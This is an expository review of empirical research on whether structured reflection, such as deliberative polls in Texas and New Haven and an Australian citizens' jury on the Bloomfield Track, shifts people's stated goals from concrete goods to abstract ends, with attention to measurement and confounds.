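# How Stated Goals Change Under Structured Reflection: The Empirical Evidence

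## What counts as a change from concrete goods to abstract ends

A stated goal is what a person says they want when asked. Town councils, pollsters, economists and designers of AI systems all collect stated goals, and people often change their answers after thinking the matter over. Some researchers prompt this thinking deliberately. They brief people, argue with them, ask them follow-up questions or have them talk with others, and then compare their answers before and after. Structured reflection means any planned procedure of this kind.

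One claim about these changes is that people begin with concrete goods and move towards abstract ends. Concrete goods are specific things, services or policies, such as a road, a lower bill or automated e-mail. Abstract ends are the general states or values for whose sake people want those goods, such as safety, fairness or time with family. The claim matters in practice to anyone building software that acts on requests. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, point out that AI systems at work usually have the request without the reason behind it, and that users often clarify, revise or discover their goals during the exchange. Their argument does not depend on the direction of those revisions.

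The claim that reflection shifts people's stated goals from concrete goods to abstract ends is easy to confuse with the claims that it makes people more public-spirited, makes them less materialistic, or leads them from means to ends. Any one of these claims could be true while the others were false, but a study of one can look like evidence for another.

### Four scales

Psychologists usually describe abstraction with a goal hierarchy, in which lower goals serve higher ones. *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit* describes three levels. "Do 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon" is at the bottom because it specifies what to do and when. "Be in good physical shape" is in the middle, and "be healthy" is at the top.

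As *Beyond concreteness* notes, writers use "abstract" both as the opposite of "concrete" and as the opposite of "specific". *On abstraction* (Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli, 2020), a study of more than 13,000 nouns, treats concreteness and specificity as separate variables. For example, justice is less concrete than a banana, and furniture is less specific than a rocking chair. A resident who first asks for a zebra crossing outside the school and later for "better roads" has become less specific, but she is still asking for something physical. An abstract end in the claim's sense is both general and intangible, so "better roads" should not count as one.

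The scale from means to final end is different from the scale from concrete to abstract. A means is something a person wants for what it brings, and a final end is something they want for its own sake. More abstract goals are often closer to final ends, but a finance minister can want economic growth, a very abstract goal, purely for the tax revenue. A swim on a hot day is concrete, yet most swimmers want it for its own sake.

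How abstract a goal is and whom it benefits are separate questions. "My own freedom" is abstract and self-regarding, while "a free clinic for the town" is concrete and other-regarding. *Using a Goal Theoretical Perspective to Reduce Negative and Promote Positive Spillover*, a study of a bike-to-work campaign, describes the most abstract goals as ideals of oneself, one's relationships or one's society, so a researcher cannot tell whom a goal benefits just from knowing that it is abstract. A public-spirited shift, meaning a move towards supporting what benefits the community even if it might leave oneself worse off, is a change only in whom the goal benefits.

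The scale from extrinsic to intrinsic comes from self-determination theory, which explains motivation through basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. In *The Structure of Goal Contents Across 15 Cultures*, Grouzet, Kasser and colleagues (2005) define intrinsic goals as those that satisfy such needs directly, among them self-acceptance, affiliation, community feeling and physical health. Extrinsic goals, such as wealth, image and popularity, aim at reward or praise and are "typically a means to some other end". This scale is still distinct from the scale from means to final end and from the scale from concrete to abstract. Popularity is an extrinsic goal, but *Rebranding exercise* lists it, along with longevity, as an example of the abstract, top-level reasons people exercise.

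Grouzet and colleagues asked 1,854 students to rate the importance of 57 life goals, which fell into 11 kinds. Two dimensions accounted for 54% and 38% of the variance in how the kinds related to one another. The dimensions ran from intrinsic to extrinsic and from self-transcendent to physical. Community feeling and physical health, for example, are both intrinsic but lie far apart on the other dimension. All 11 kinds are general aims, so a person who moves from wealth to friendship on this questionnaire has moved from extrinsic to intrinsic but not from concrete to abstract. The same is true of questionnaires built on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values.

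### One resident, four answers

A hypothetical resident lives in a town with a main road running through it. When a council officer asks what she wants for the neighbourhood, she says "build the bypass". After some reflection she names a quiet street, then safe children, then a good family life. A coder might score her answers as follows.

| Answer | Concrete to abstract | Means to final end | Self-regarding to other-regarding | Extrinsic to intrinsic |
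|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the bypass | Concrete: one named project | Means | Unclear: she has not said whom it is for | No score: a road is not a life goal |
| A quiet street | A little more abstract: several measures could bring it about | Partly a means, partly an end in itself | Herself and her neighbours | Unclear: closest to comfort or pleasure |
| Safe children | More abstract | Mostly a final end | Her own children, or perhaps all the town's | Probably intrinsic |
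| A good family life | Abstract | Final end | Herself and her household | Intrinsic |

Her answers become steadily more abstract and closer to a final end, but not steadily more concerned with other people. The last answer covers fewer people than the quiet street did, so a researcher who reported a public-spirited shift would be wrong. She also didn't turn away from extrinsic goals, since she never stated one.

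"Safe children" is the hardest answer to classify. Grouzet and colleagues started with two opposed predictions, that safety would group with power or that it would group with basic human needs, and found that it belonged with the intrinsic goals. But their questionnaire asked about threats to the respondent's own safety. *Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations Using Network Analysis* (Martela, Bradshaw and Ryan, 2019) also treats safety as closer to the intrinsic end, but describes it as a protective motive that matters to people mainly when they feel threatened. A coder would need a rule for such cases before seeing any answers.

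Her neighbour could start with the same bypass, then move to a better price for his house, then to being well off, and then to being important in the town. His goals would become about as abstract as hers, but he would end with wealth and popularity. A study that scored only abstraction would record the same change for both of them.

### How and why: action identification

Both residents could give all four answers without changing their minds about anything. The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner built their action identification theory on the observation that one act has many true descriptions, some about how a person does it and some about why. In *Preferred Levels of Agency*, Dubourg, Chevallier and Chambon give the example of a person turning a key, who with the same hand movement is also locking a door, securing a home and protecting a family.

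On this theory, people tend to describe an act at the highest level they can sustain, and they drop to a lower level when the act becomes difficult. A resident may talk only about junctions and noise barriers during a planning dispute but talk about the children over a relaxed dinner. So the level of an answer depends partly on the circumstances. It also depends partly on the question, because an interviewer who asks "why?" is requesting a higher-level description. The interview method called laddering relies on this.

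The links between levels also branch in both directions. Dubourg and colleagues note that the higher a goal is in the hierarchy, the more ways there are to reach it. A good family life might call for a bypass, a shorter working week or a move to another town. The same action can also serve different higher goals. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers long-term goals from what people do on their computers, and they found it necessary to let users correct the result. Someone comparing house prices and schools in another city might want lower living costs, a settled home to raise children in, or a way out of a place that no longer feels like theirs, and watching them for longer would not always show which.

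### Uncovered, constructed or only said differently

If the resident's answer really does differ after reflection, she may have uncovered a goal she already had but had not mentioned, such as keeping children safe. She may instead have constructed that goal during the procedure. Or she may have found a new way to describe the road she wanted from the start.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while a researcher is asking about them. His main evidence comes from gambles. In a Las Vegas casino, players chose between a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and one with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. About half chose the safer bet, but 87% of those players put a higher price on the riskier one. If the players had a settled ranking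 of the two bets, their choices and prices should have agreed.

That result is solid for gambles, but how far it extends is less certain. Slovic himself reports that the reversals disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *The Synthesis of Preference* discusses the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson's argument that some preferences are inherent, and that many demonstrations of constructed preferences may partly reflect the methods used and people's difficulty judging absolute values. A parent's wish for safe children is a better candidate for an inherent preference than the price someone would put on a lottery ticket.

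"Constructed" is also ambiguous. *Values and preferences* (2011) distinguishes preferences that are sensitive to context from preferences that people calculate on the spot. In the meeting, the resident might work out and state for the first time that she wants a quiet street, based on a dislike of lorries that she has had for years.

A constructed goal can still be real. *The Emergence of Action* (Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues, 1984) reports two experiments on the idea that people sometimes adopt a new understanding of what they are doing and then act on that understanding. For example, a resident who came to see her campaign for the road as a campaign for children might then demand a crossing patrol, which she had never thought of before.

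People can change how they describe a goal without changing the goal itself. Vallacher, Wegner and Frederick (1987) discuss theories of self-presentation, which assume that people try to get others to interpret their actions in a preferred way. In a public meeting, for example, someone who wants less noise under their window might talk about keeping children safe because it sounds better.

Later choices help to tell these cases apart. The council might offer the resident a lorry ban that would make her street as quiet as the bypass would, at a fraction of the cost. If she now prefers the ban, she is judging the options by her new goal. If she still accepts only the bypass, she has probably changed just her wording, or she has another reason that she has not given. It is harder to tell whether she uncovered a goal or constructed one, because both kinds can guide what she does next. Researchers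 can look for signs of the goal in her earlier conduct, such as years of walking the children to school by a longer and safer route. They can also send similar people through different procedures. If the goals those people reach vary with the procedure, construction becomes the more likely explanation.

### What a good test needs

To test the claim directly, a study needs to ask the same open question before and after reflection, use coders who do not know which answer came first, and include a control group and a later follow-up.

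The wording of the question has to stay the same. A researcher who asks "what do you want?" in the morning and "why does that matter to you?" in the afternoon will collect more abstract answers in the afternoon even if no one has changed their mind. The question also has to be open, because fixed lists of answers can measure abstraction poorly. The most widely used measure of abstraction, Vallacher and Wegner's Behavior Identification Form, names an act and has people choose between a description of how it is done and one of why. Dubourg and colleagues object that the form scores every "why" as equally abstract, whether it is a modest practical purpose or an overarching value. They add that people's choices shift with the difficulty of the task and with their own expertise.

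A large replication project found a more serious fault in the form, whose paired descriptions differ in pleasantness as well as abstractness. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, in space, in likelihood or from themselves. The researchers gave the form to 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Distance in time raised abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment, and distance in space raised it by 0.04, compared with 0.55. Social distance appeared to lower abstraction by 0.27, but that effect fell to 0.006 once the researchers corrected for pleasantness. Residents who come out of a friendly weekend of discussion might pick the more abstract description because it is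 pleasanter, and a researcher using the form would then record a rise in abstraction.

Other measures of abstraction are not easy substitutes. Before the project began, Calderon and colleagues tested five measures by telling people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms, and only scores on the Behavior Identification Form changed as they should. The wider literature also can't be relied on to show that merely thinking about the distant future makes people's goals more abstract. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 published studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

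Open-ended answers need coding, and coders who expect reflection to make goals more abstract may rate later answers as more abstract. To prevent this, researchers can shuffle the answers, remove phrases that reveal when they were given, such as "after our discussion", and have coders apply written rules. Dubourg and colleagues asked people to describe their personal goals in their own words and had a language model score the descriptions for abstraction. People who had said on a questionnaire that they preferred abstract goals also wrote more abstract descriptions. The study compared different people and did not ask them to reflect, but researchers could use the same scoring method on answers from before and after a reflection procedure.

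The control group deals mainly with regression to the mean. Suppose coders score answers from 1, the most concrete, to 5, and a council invites only residents whose first answer scored 1. Some of them always answer that concretely. Others did so only that day, perhaps because they had just driven over a pothole. When the council asks again, this second group will return to their usual 2 or 3, and the average will rise even if nobody has reflected. The limits of the scale add to the effect, since nobody can score below 1. Epstein (2025) studies the effect of these limits in opinion surveys and proposes ways to separate it from true changes of opinion. A control group of residents picked in the same way, and randomly assigned to answer twice without the procedure, would show the same drift, which the researcher could subtract.

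That kind of control group does less to correct for participants' wish to please. After two days with a moderator asking about their values, participants can tell what sort of answer would be welcome, while the control group has had no such hint. A better comparison group would spend as much time with an equally friendly moderator, discussing practical details instead of values, and someone unconnected with either session would ask both groups the final question.

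A later follow-up is needed because changes made while deciding can fade quickly. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate job features such as salary, holidays, commute and office, then to choose between two job offers and rate the features again. The second ratings had shifted to favour whichever job the students had picked, but a week later their ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to where they started. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes. Ratings of importance recovered more slowly. On a scale from 0 to 8, the weight students gave to the weak points of their chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57 when they chose, and had risen only to 4.75 a week later. The job offers were imaginary and the groups small, so the exact timing may not carry over to a resident and her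 road. But a researcher who asks only at the end of the session cannot tell whether a change of goal will last even a week.

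## Deliberative polls: answers before and after a weekend of discussion

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers the same questions before and after a weekend of discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method to estimate what people would think about a public issue if they knew more about it and had talked it over. Researchers who believe that discussion makes people more public-spirited rely heavily on these polls as evidence.

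### From the first phone call to the second questionnaire

*Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) describes how deliberative polls held by eight Texas electricity companies between 1996 and 1998 worked. State regulators required the companies to take account of customers' preferences when planning future supplies, but most customers had no settled views on power stations, and open meetings mainly drew people who represented special interests.

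Interviewers first gave a questionnaire by telephone to a random sample of roughly 800 to 1,500 people. At the end of the call, they invited each person to the weekend, offering $50 for agreeing to come and another $100 to $150 for attending and completing the second questionnaire. Those who accepted received a briefing document with the main arguments for and against each option. The committee that prepared it included representatives of consumers, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users, and every member had to accept the document as fair.

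At the event, the organisers divided participants at random into groups of 12 to 20, each with a trained moderator. The groups discussed the options and worked out questions, which they then put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. At the end, everyone answered the original questions again on paper. Participants did not have to reach a consensus or a joint decision.

Participants learned a good deal. In the first poll, held by Central Power and Light in Corpus Christi, the share of participants who knew which energy source produced most of their electricity rose from 20% to 68%.

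The sample became less random as people declined to take part. Fewer than a quarter of the people interviewed came to the weekend, and the overall response rate averaged 7.7%. Participants differed from the other interviewees on only 6% of the policy questions, but they knew more about electricity and more of them were already managing their energy use at home. Customers with no interest in the subject might have reacted differently to the discussion.

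### What changed in Texas

*Does Deliberation Increase Public‐Spiritedness?* (Wang, Fishkin and Luskin, 2020) analysed the polls from seven of the service areas for a public-spirited shift, measured by willingness to pay. After the weekend, participants were willing to pay more for renewable energy, for conservation and for meeting everyone's basic needs.

In their earlier analysis, Luskin and colleagues found that the share of participants willing to pay something extra for wind or solar power rose from 52% to 84% across all eight polls. The sums were small. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that the median offer for renewable energy was between $1 and $5 a month before the event, depending on the company, and between $1.50 and $6.50 afterwards. For energy efficiency, the median had been zero at every company but one, and rose to between $1 and $3.

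People can become willing to pay for something without becoming more public-spirited. Luskin and colleagues suspect that many participants had simply learned how little each household would have to pay for benefits they already wanted. Lehr and colleagues, who watched more than 100 of the small-group discussions, heard people describe renewable energy as an investment that would make power cheaper and more reliable later, which is a self-interested reason to pay $2 a month now.

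The offers also converged, as people who had named large sums lowered them and people who had offered little or nothing raised theirs. Regression to the mean would produce some of this convergence without any reflection. But it would not by itself raise the share of people willing to pay from 52% to 84%, because about as many people would switch from offering something to offering nothing as the reverse.

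The question about basic needs is better evidence of public spirit, because most customers gain little when a poorer neighbour can afford electricity. Three of the companies used nearly identical questionnaires, and Luskin and colleagues report the average ratings before and after the discussions for each.

| Importance, from 0 to 10 | Central Power and Light | West Texas Utilities | Southwestern Electric Power |
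|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting everyone's basic needs | 8.50 → 8.46 | 8.73 → 8.91 | 8.85 → 8.80 |
| Meeting basic needs even if it is expensive | 6.31 → 6.98 | 6.77 → 7.62 | 6.79 → 7.49 |
| Reducing pollution | 8.94 → 9.33 | 8.79 → 8.86 | 9.14 → 9.13 |
| Reducing pollution even if it is expensive | 6.90 → 7.98 | 6.74 → 7.49 | 6.98 → 7.71 |
| Using the cheapest fuel | 8.66 → 7.58 | 8.69 → 7.31 | 8.61 → 7.24 |
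| Using renewable energy | 8.97 → 8.55 | 9.27 → 9.02 | 9.25 → 8.60 |

Participants rated basic needs and clean air near the top of the scale when they arrived, and their ratings mostly stayed the same. However, they became more willing to accept a cost for these ends. This fits the definition of a public-spirited shift, but it is not a move towards a more abstract end, because the end is the same in both versions of the question.

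The fall in the importance of the cheapest fuel looks more like the first half of the claim, that concrete goods become less important. But efficiency, a concrete measure, gained support in every poll, while support for putting renewable energy first, also a concrete good, often fell. Before the weekend, according to Lehr and colleagues, more than half of the customers wanted their company to pursue renewable energy first, and between 5% and 25% chose efficiency. On a priority scale from 1 to 4, reducing the need for electricity through efficiency rose from 1.89 to 2.90 in the first poll and by 0.75 and 1.13 points in the other two. Participants had learned that wind and solar power could not yet meet all of the demand and that efficiency was cheap, and they mostly switched from one means to another.

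One set of answers comes closer to the claim. Participants also ranked several aims, and in all three polls environmental quality moved up while the use of renewable energy moved down, as if people were keeping the goal but caring less about a favourite way of reaching it. However, the aims in two of the polls included "using a mix of resources", which is a policy about how to generate power, and it gained more than environmental quality did.

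Lehr and colleagues conclude that participants' values stayed relatively stable while their choices among energy options changed. Two of the four had helped to stage the polls, and they say they expected this result, but the ratings above mostly support their conclusion. However, Luskin and colleagues found statistically significant changes on half of the questions they classed as values, compared with 42% of those about policies. The changes in values were mostly small.

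None of the Texas polls had a control group. Luskin and colleagues reply that nothing in the news about electricity could have moved opinion in those weeks. They also argue that a persuasive speaker in Corpus Christi can't explain a similar shift in Shreveport. The companies used 231 experts across the eight events, and none appeared at all eight. The first three polls, which can be compared most closely, showed no significant changes in opposite directions on any question.

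There is less evidence that the changes lasted. More than a year after its poll, Central Power and Light asked the participants about a plan to charge every customer 25 to 50 cents a month for a wind farm. Lehr and colleagues report that the participants found the plan acceptable or thought the company could do more. But most of them had offered to pay much more than that during the weekend, so they would probably have given the same answer even if much of the shift had worn off.

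### Whether the format favours public-spirited answers

A British deliberative poll measured public spirit without mentioning money by asking participants whether voters should always put the public's interest before their own and their family's. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on empathy and common interest* reports that agreement rose significantly. Unlike most items in these polls, the question is about a general principle. But it was already about a general principle before the discussion, so the rise is again a change in whom people think they should serve, not in how abstract their goals are. Agreeing with the principle also does not mean that someone will vote by it.

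The British result could also reflect participants' wish to please. After two days discussing a public question with strangers from other walks of life, people may feel awkward writing that they vote for whatever suits their family, even on an anonymous form.

Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, looked for such a bias in polls on many subjects, from trade to energy. They collected 65 survey statements on which participants had changed their answers significantly. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated how strongly each statement expressed certain values. The researchers then checked whether agreement had risen more for statements that expressed a given value more strongly.

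They found no tilt towards liberal or conservative statements, with a correlation of 0.02. Cosmopolitan statements, which treat issues as matters for cooperation across borders, gained support, with a correlation of 0.21. The correlations for egalitarian and collectivist statements were 0.17 and 0.11. These relationships are weak, and even the largest accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how much opinions moved. The evidence for a shift towards collectivist statements may be weaker than the paper suggests, since a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements would have a one-tailed p-value of about 0.19, and the paper gives 0.09.

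Gastil and colleagues could use only statements on which opinion had changed, because the organisers had not published the rest. If participants had seen a hundred other egalitarian statements and not changed their opinions on any of them, the analysis would not show it.

When the statements are broken down by type, the clearest shifts came on the 25 about how the world works, such as whether free trade creates jobs. Among these, the correlation was 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. The 19 statements of opinion or value and the 21 policy recommendations showed no comparable pattern, although only large effects would be detectable in groups that small. Participants may have changed their beliefs about trade or the environment while still wanting much the same things.

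Gastil and colleagues suggest that priming could produce a bias of this kind. After people spend a weekend looking for the common good, they think of it more easily when filling in the form, whether or not they care about it more than before. If so, the shift in their answers would weaken within a few days.

Fishkin and Luskin (2005) had already defended the method, arguing that the process neither biases opinions nor polarises them. The balanced documents and opposing experts protect well against a slanted presentation of the issue, but less well against priming, because even a balanced argument about what is best for the region can lead participants to think in terms of the region's interests. A study could test for priming by giving all participants the same documents and experts, but asking a random half to decide as members of the community and the other half as heads of their own households.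 If both halves became equally willing to pay for their neighbours' electricity, the common-good framing would be unlikely to be the cause.

Some theorists do not want discussion to push people towards the common good. Involve cites the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Jane Mansbridge, who warn that too much emphasis on common interests can hide real conflicts. They want participants to examine their own interests as well, partly because people may discover that they "really wanted A rather than B". A weekend of such discussion might help people discover their goals and lead them to give more weight to their own interests in their answers.

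### What discussion adds to briefing

A participant in a deliberative poll reads a document, talks to family about it, hears experts and argues with strangers. Researchers need a suitable comparison to find out which of these activities affects the participant's answers.

America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in 2019, brought together more than 500 registered voters to discuss five major issues. The organisers put the same questions to a control group that did not attend, so events in the news can't easily explain the differences between the groups. About a year later the participants still differed from the control group in how they voted, apparently because the weekend had made them more engaged in politics. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than anything from Texas. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing, because the control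 group had neither. The researchers also measured opinions on specific policies, feelings towards the other party and voting, none of which shows whether anyone's goals had become more general.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, came closer to isolating the effect of discussion with an experiment in and around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The 132 participants in their analysis considered whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share some of the property tax from new businesses or each keep its own. Everyone received briefing materials on both issues. On Saturday morning, a randomly chosen half discussed the tax while the other half discussed the airport, and then everyone filled in the questionnaire. In the afternoon, the two halves swapped issues.

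The researchers scored attitudes to the tax from -1, for full local control, to 1, for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. By lunchtime, the groups that had discussed the tax had moved from -0.15 to 0.16, while those that had discussed the airport had hardly moved, from -0.07 to -0.09. The airport groups had read the same briefing, but it had made almost no difference to their views on the tax. Their score rose to 0.23 after they discussed the tax too.

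This result also counts against the simplest version of the priming objection, that the setting alone makes people more public-spirited. The airport groups had spent the morning discussing what would be good for the region with a trained moderator and a mixed set of neighbours, but they had not become more supportive of sharing tax revenue before anyone raised that subject. It remains possible that the common-good setting affects only the issue being discussed.

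Discussion added much less on the airport. Support for expansion had slipped in both halves by lunchtime, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Farrar and colleagues think this is because people had already debated expansion. The main regional newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. If they are right, discussion should most change the goals that people have rarely had to explain. This is only a reasonable guess, because there are just two issues to compare.

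"Discussion" here includes the sessions with experts, which the design did not separate from the small groups. Participants also learned a lot. Among those who discussed the tax first, correct answers to factual questions about it rose from 24% to 64% by lunchtime, compared with a rise from 27% to 34% in the other half. One question was whether state law allows towns to share property tax. Finding out that a policy is legal gives someone a good reason to support it without any change in goals.

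Farrar and colleagues describe two ways discussion could change opinions. People might connect policies more accurately to the interests and values they already have, which would be a form of uncovering, or they might redefine those interests and reweight their values, which is closer to construction. To tell the two apart, the researchers propose comparing how well traits such as income and education predict opinions before and after the weekend. The traits should predict opinions better afterward if people are working out what suits them, and less well if they are coming to think in terms of a wider public interest.

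The evidence slightly favours the view that participants changed their minds for reasons other than self-interest. In New Haven, city residents and people from the surrounding towns moved in the same direction and by the same amount, although sharing tax revenue would probably not have benefited them all equally. In Texas, Luskin and colleagues looked at six areas of policy and found that traits such as income, education and the size of the electricity bill explained at most about 7% of the variation in how people's attitudes changed. If customers had mainly been calculating what was best for their own households, the attitudes of rich and poor should have diverged more. But while the New Haven participants became keener on voluntary cooperation, they turned further against compulsory sharing, the one option that would have forced reluctant towns to contribute.

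### Pressure within the group

People also change their answers to fit in. If that were the main reason answers changed, opinions within each small group should become more similar, groups that leaned one way should move further in that direction, and opinions should shift towards those of the men, the better educated and the better off.

Political scientists have looked for all three patterns in 21 deliberative polls, including three from Texas, with 372 small groups and 139 measures of opinion on policy. They counted each group's opinions on each issue as one case, for a total of 2,601. Members came closer together in about 60% of cases, but only slightly, with the standard deviation within groups shrinking by an average of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45% of cases, so moderation was a little more common. They moved towards the starting position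 of their more advantaged members in slightly under half of cases. Opinions did change, as the average for the whole sample typically moved by about 0.09.

The format may explain why participants conformed so little. They don't have to agree on anything, moderators discourage shows of hands, and the questionnaires are anonymous. Groups that must produce a joint verdict could conform more.

This analysis is convincing about pressure that differs from group to group, but it can't rule out pressure that acts on every group alike. Suppose the setting nudged all the participants in Texas one point towards paying for their neighbours' electricity. The spread within each group would stay the same, so the researchers would find no convergence even though the format itself had favoured public-spirited answers.

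### How few questions are about goals

Most questions in deliberative polls are about policies, facts or the likely effects of policies. Luskin and colleagues compared answers to 374 items before and after the Texas weekends, and classed 18 of the items, about 5%, as values. All but one of the 18 came from the first three polls. The count depends on how one defines a value, since a rating of how important economic growth is could be classed as a value or as an attitude to policy.

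Other polls provide no more evidence of how goals change. Gastil and colleagues classified 19 of their 65 statements as opinions and values, but their example of this type is approval of the No Child Left Behind Act, an American education law. The Center for Deliberative Opinion Research's 2007 energy poll in Vermont focused mainly on how much the state should rely on efficiency and on various sources of power. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The organisers used control groups, but the subject was proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers.

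The few questions that do concern goals are also poorly suited to testing whether people move from concrete goals to abstract ones, because respondents only rate how much a named goal matters. The resident who wants a bypass would probably rate "keeping children safe" 9 out of 10 on both Friday and Sunday. Only an open question about what she wants would show if her answer had changed from a bypass on Friday to safe children on Sunday.

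A November 2025 forum on AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, came closer to asking people for their goals. It used Stanford's deliberative polling method with 503 people from India and the United States, and companies including Microsoft, PayPal and DoorDash took part. The organisers wanted to learn what an informed public would like AI "to do for them", according to Stanford's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. One of the guiding questions listed on Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* was where users see the most value in agents. A participant can answer that by naming a task, such as booking flights or sorting e-mail, without mentioning what the saved time is for. Stanford announced another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. Its organisers could test the claim directly, at little extra cost,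 by asking each participant an open question about what they want from an agent at the start and again at the end.

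## Citizens' juries and assemblies

A citizens' jury brings together a dozen or so members of the public for several days to hear witnesses on one question and write recommendations. A citizens' assembly does much the same over several weekends, often with a hundred or more people. Organisers usually select the members at random within categories such as age and sex, so that the group roughly resembles the population. Jurors and assembly members have to produce a joint text, although they can record disagreements in it, whereas participants in a deliberative poll only fill in their own questionnaires.

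A jury of 12 people is too small for its average to be good evidence about the public, but researchers can follow each member from start to finish. Private questionnaires are better evidence of each member's goals than the text the members negotiate together. An unusually full set of these questionnaires is available from one Australian jury.

### The Bloomfield Track

The Bloomfield Track is a 30-kilometre road through the Daintree rainforest in Far North Queensland that only four-wheel-drive vehicles can use. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) recounts how a single bulldozer cut the road in the 1980s while protesters buried themselves up to their necks. Fifteen years later environmental groups still wanted it closed. Many of the 700 to 900 people living at its northern end wanted it kept open, although they resented the tourist traffic.

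In 2000, researchers at the Australian National University asked a jury of 12 people from the region what they would recommend for the future management of the track. The researchers also listed matters for the jury to consider, including community access, the cultural values of local Aboriginal people, World Heritage values and economic impacts. The jurors spent the first day visiting the track and the next two questioning witnesses, among them an engineer, a reef specialist and two mayors. On the fourth day they discussed the evidence and wrote their report.

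The jurors filled in a private questionnaire on the first morning, at the end of the third day and after finishing the report. In one part, they sorted statements about the track by how strongly they agreed or disagreed with them. Some statements expressed values, such as "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas such as the Daintree". Others made factual claims, such as that erosion from the track was permanently damaging the coral reefs. In the other part, jurors ranked five options for the road. Niemeyer and Blamey print every juror's ranking, so readers can count how many put each option first or last.

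| Option | First choice, before → after | Last choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Seal the road with bitumen | 2 → 0 | 3 → 11 |
| Upgrade it to a dirt road for ordinary cars | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Stabilise the trouble spots only | 4 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Leave it as it is | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Close it and restore the land | 2 → 7 | 7 → 0 |

At the start, closing the track would have lost a head-to-head vote against each of the other four options. By the end it would have beaten all four, though only by seven votes to five against leaving the track as it was. But one of the two jurors who had arrived wanting the track closed ended up preferring to leave it as it was.

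The jurors split the same way in their report. Seven recommended closing the track in stages over 10 to 15 years, and five wanted to keep it open without upgrading it, but with controls on vehicles. All 12 opposed building facilities along the track or improving its surface.

### Symbols and the concerns behind them

Niemeyer and Blamey think most jurors arrived with opinions based on symbols, meaning simple, emotive claims that campaigners had repeated for years. The two most powerful claims were that mud from the track was killing the reef and that the northern communities depended on the track.

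Questioning weakened both claims. Researchers had surveyed the reef and found no damage, although the jurors later argued among themselves that this did not prove there was none. The case for access weakened when jurors learned that the authorities were already sealing an inland route. One witness said that residents drove down the track in the dry season because shopping was cheaper in the south. The jurors asked whether it would still be cheaper than shopping in Cooktown after fuel and wear on the vehicle. One juror, under the pseudonym Aswad, wrote afterwards that locals used the coast road because it was "relaxing", which he did not think was a great reason to keep it open.

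In *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation*, Niemeyer (2011) argues from two case studies that deliberation corrects distortions in what the public wants, whether they come from deliberate manipulation or from too much attention to symbolically potent issues. On this account, the jurors already had the underlying concerns, but the campaigns had interfered with how they applied those concerns to the decision about the road.

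*The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) analyses the jury and shows that people's goals can be only loosely linked to the option they prefer. It describes four viewpoints on the track, two of which put the environment ahead of community access and accepted that the existing road was harming it. People holding one of these, the preservationists, wanted to close the road. People holding the other wanted to upgrade it because they thought a better surface would reduce the runoff. Knowing only that a juror supported the upgrade was therefore not enough to tell whether they cared most about the rainforest or about residents. Niemeyer and Dryzek also report that people of all four viewpoints accepted both the environment and the community as legitimate concerns.

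So there is strong evidence that people changed the means they wanted, but little evidence that they changed their ends. The jury evidence that comes closest to supporting the claim about abstraction is a comment by a juror called Koda. He said the site visit had got him "thinking about the big picture issues", and that local access was not a good enough reason to compromise the area's "intrinsic values". His preference had changed from stabilising the trouble spots to closure. His reasons at the end were certainly abstract, but nobody had asked him an open question about his reasons at the start, so he may have had the same ones then.

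Other jurors' reasons became more concrete. Many were impressed by the argument that each small repair would make the next upgrade more likely, eventually bringing a highway and housing to the rainforest. They heard that the track cost about 50,000 Australian dollars a year to maintain, while residents near its northern end paid about 6,000 in local taxes. The five who wanted to keep it open took a more specific and careful position than "residents need their road", saying they would favour closure if someone produced evidence of harm to the forest or the reef.

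Chance also played a part. On the first day the bus was running late and had to turn round 10 kilometres short of the river, on the steepest section of the track, where the jurors got out onto fresh concrete in the middle of the rainforest. Niemeyer and Blamey regard this as a turning point. They concede that if the bus had been on time, it would have taken the jurors to the isolated communities, which might have strengthened the case for the road in the same way. Two community groups had also refused to give evidence. If the jurors already cared about both the forest and the residents, they did not form either concern that week, but the weight they gave to each may have depended on where the bus stopped.

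### Listening, thinking and talking

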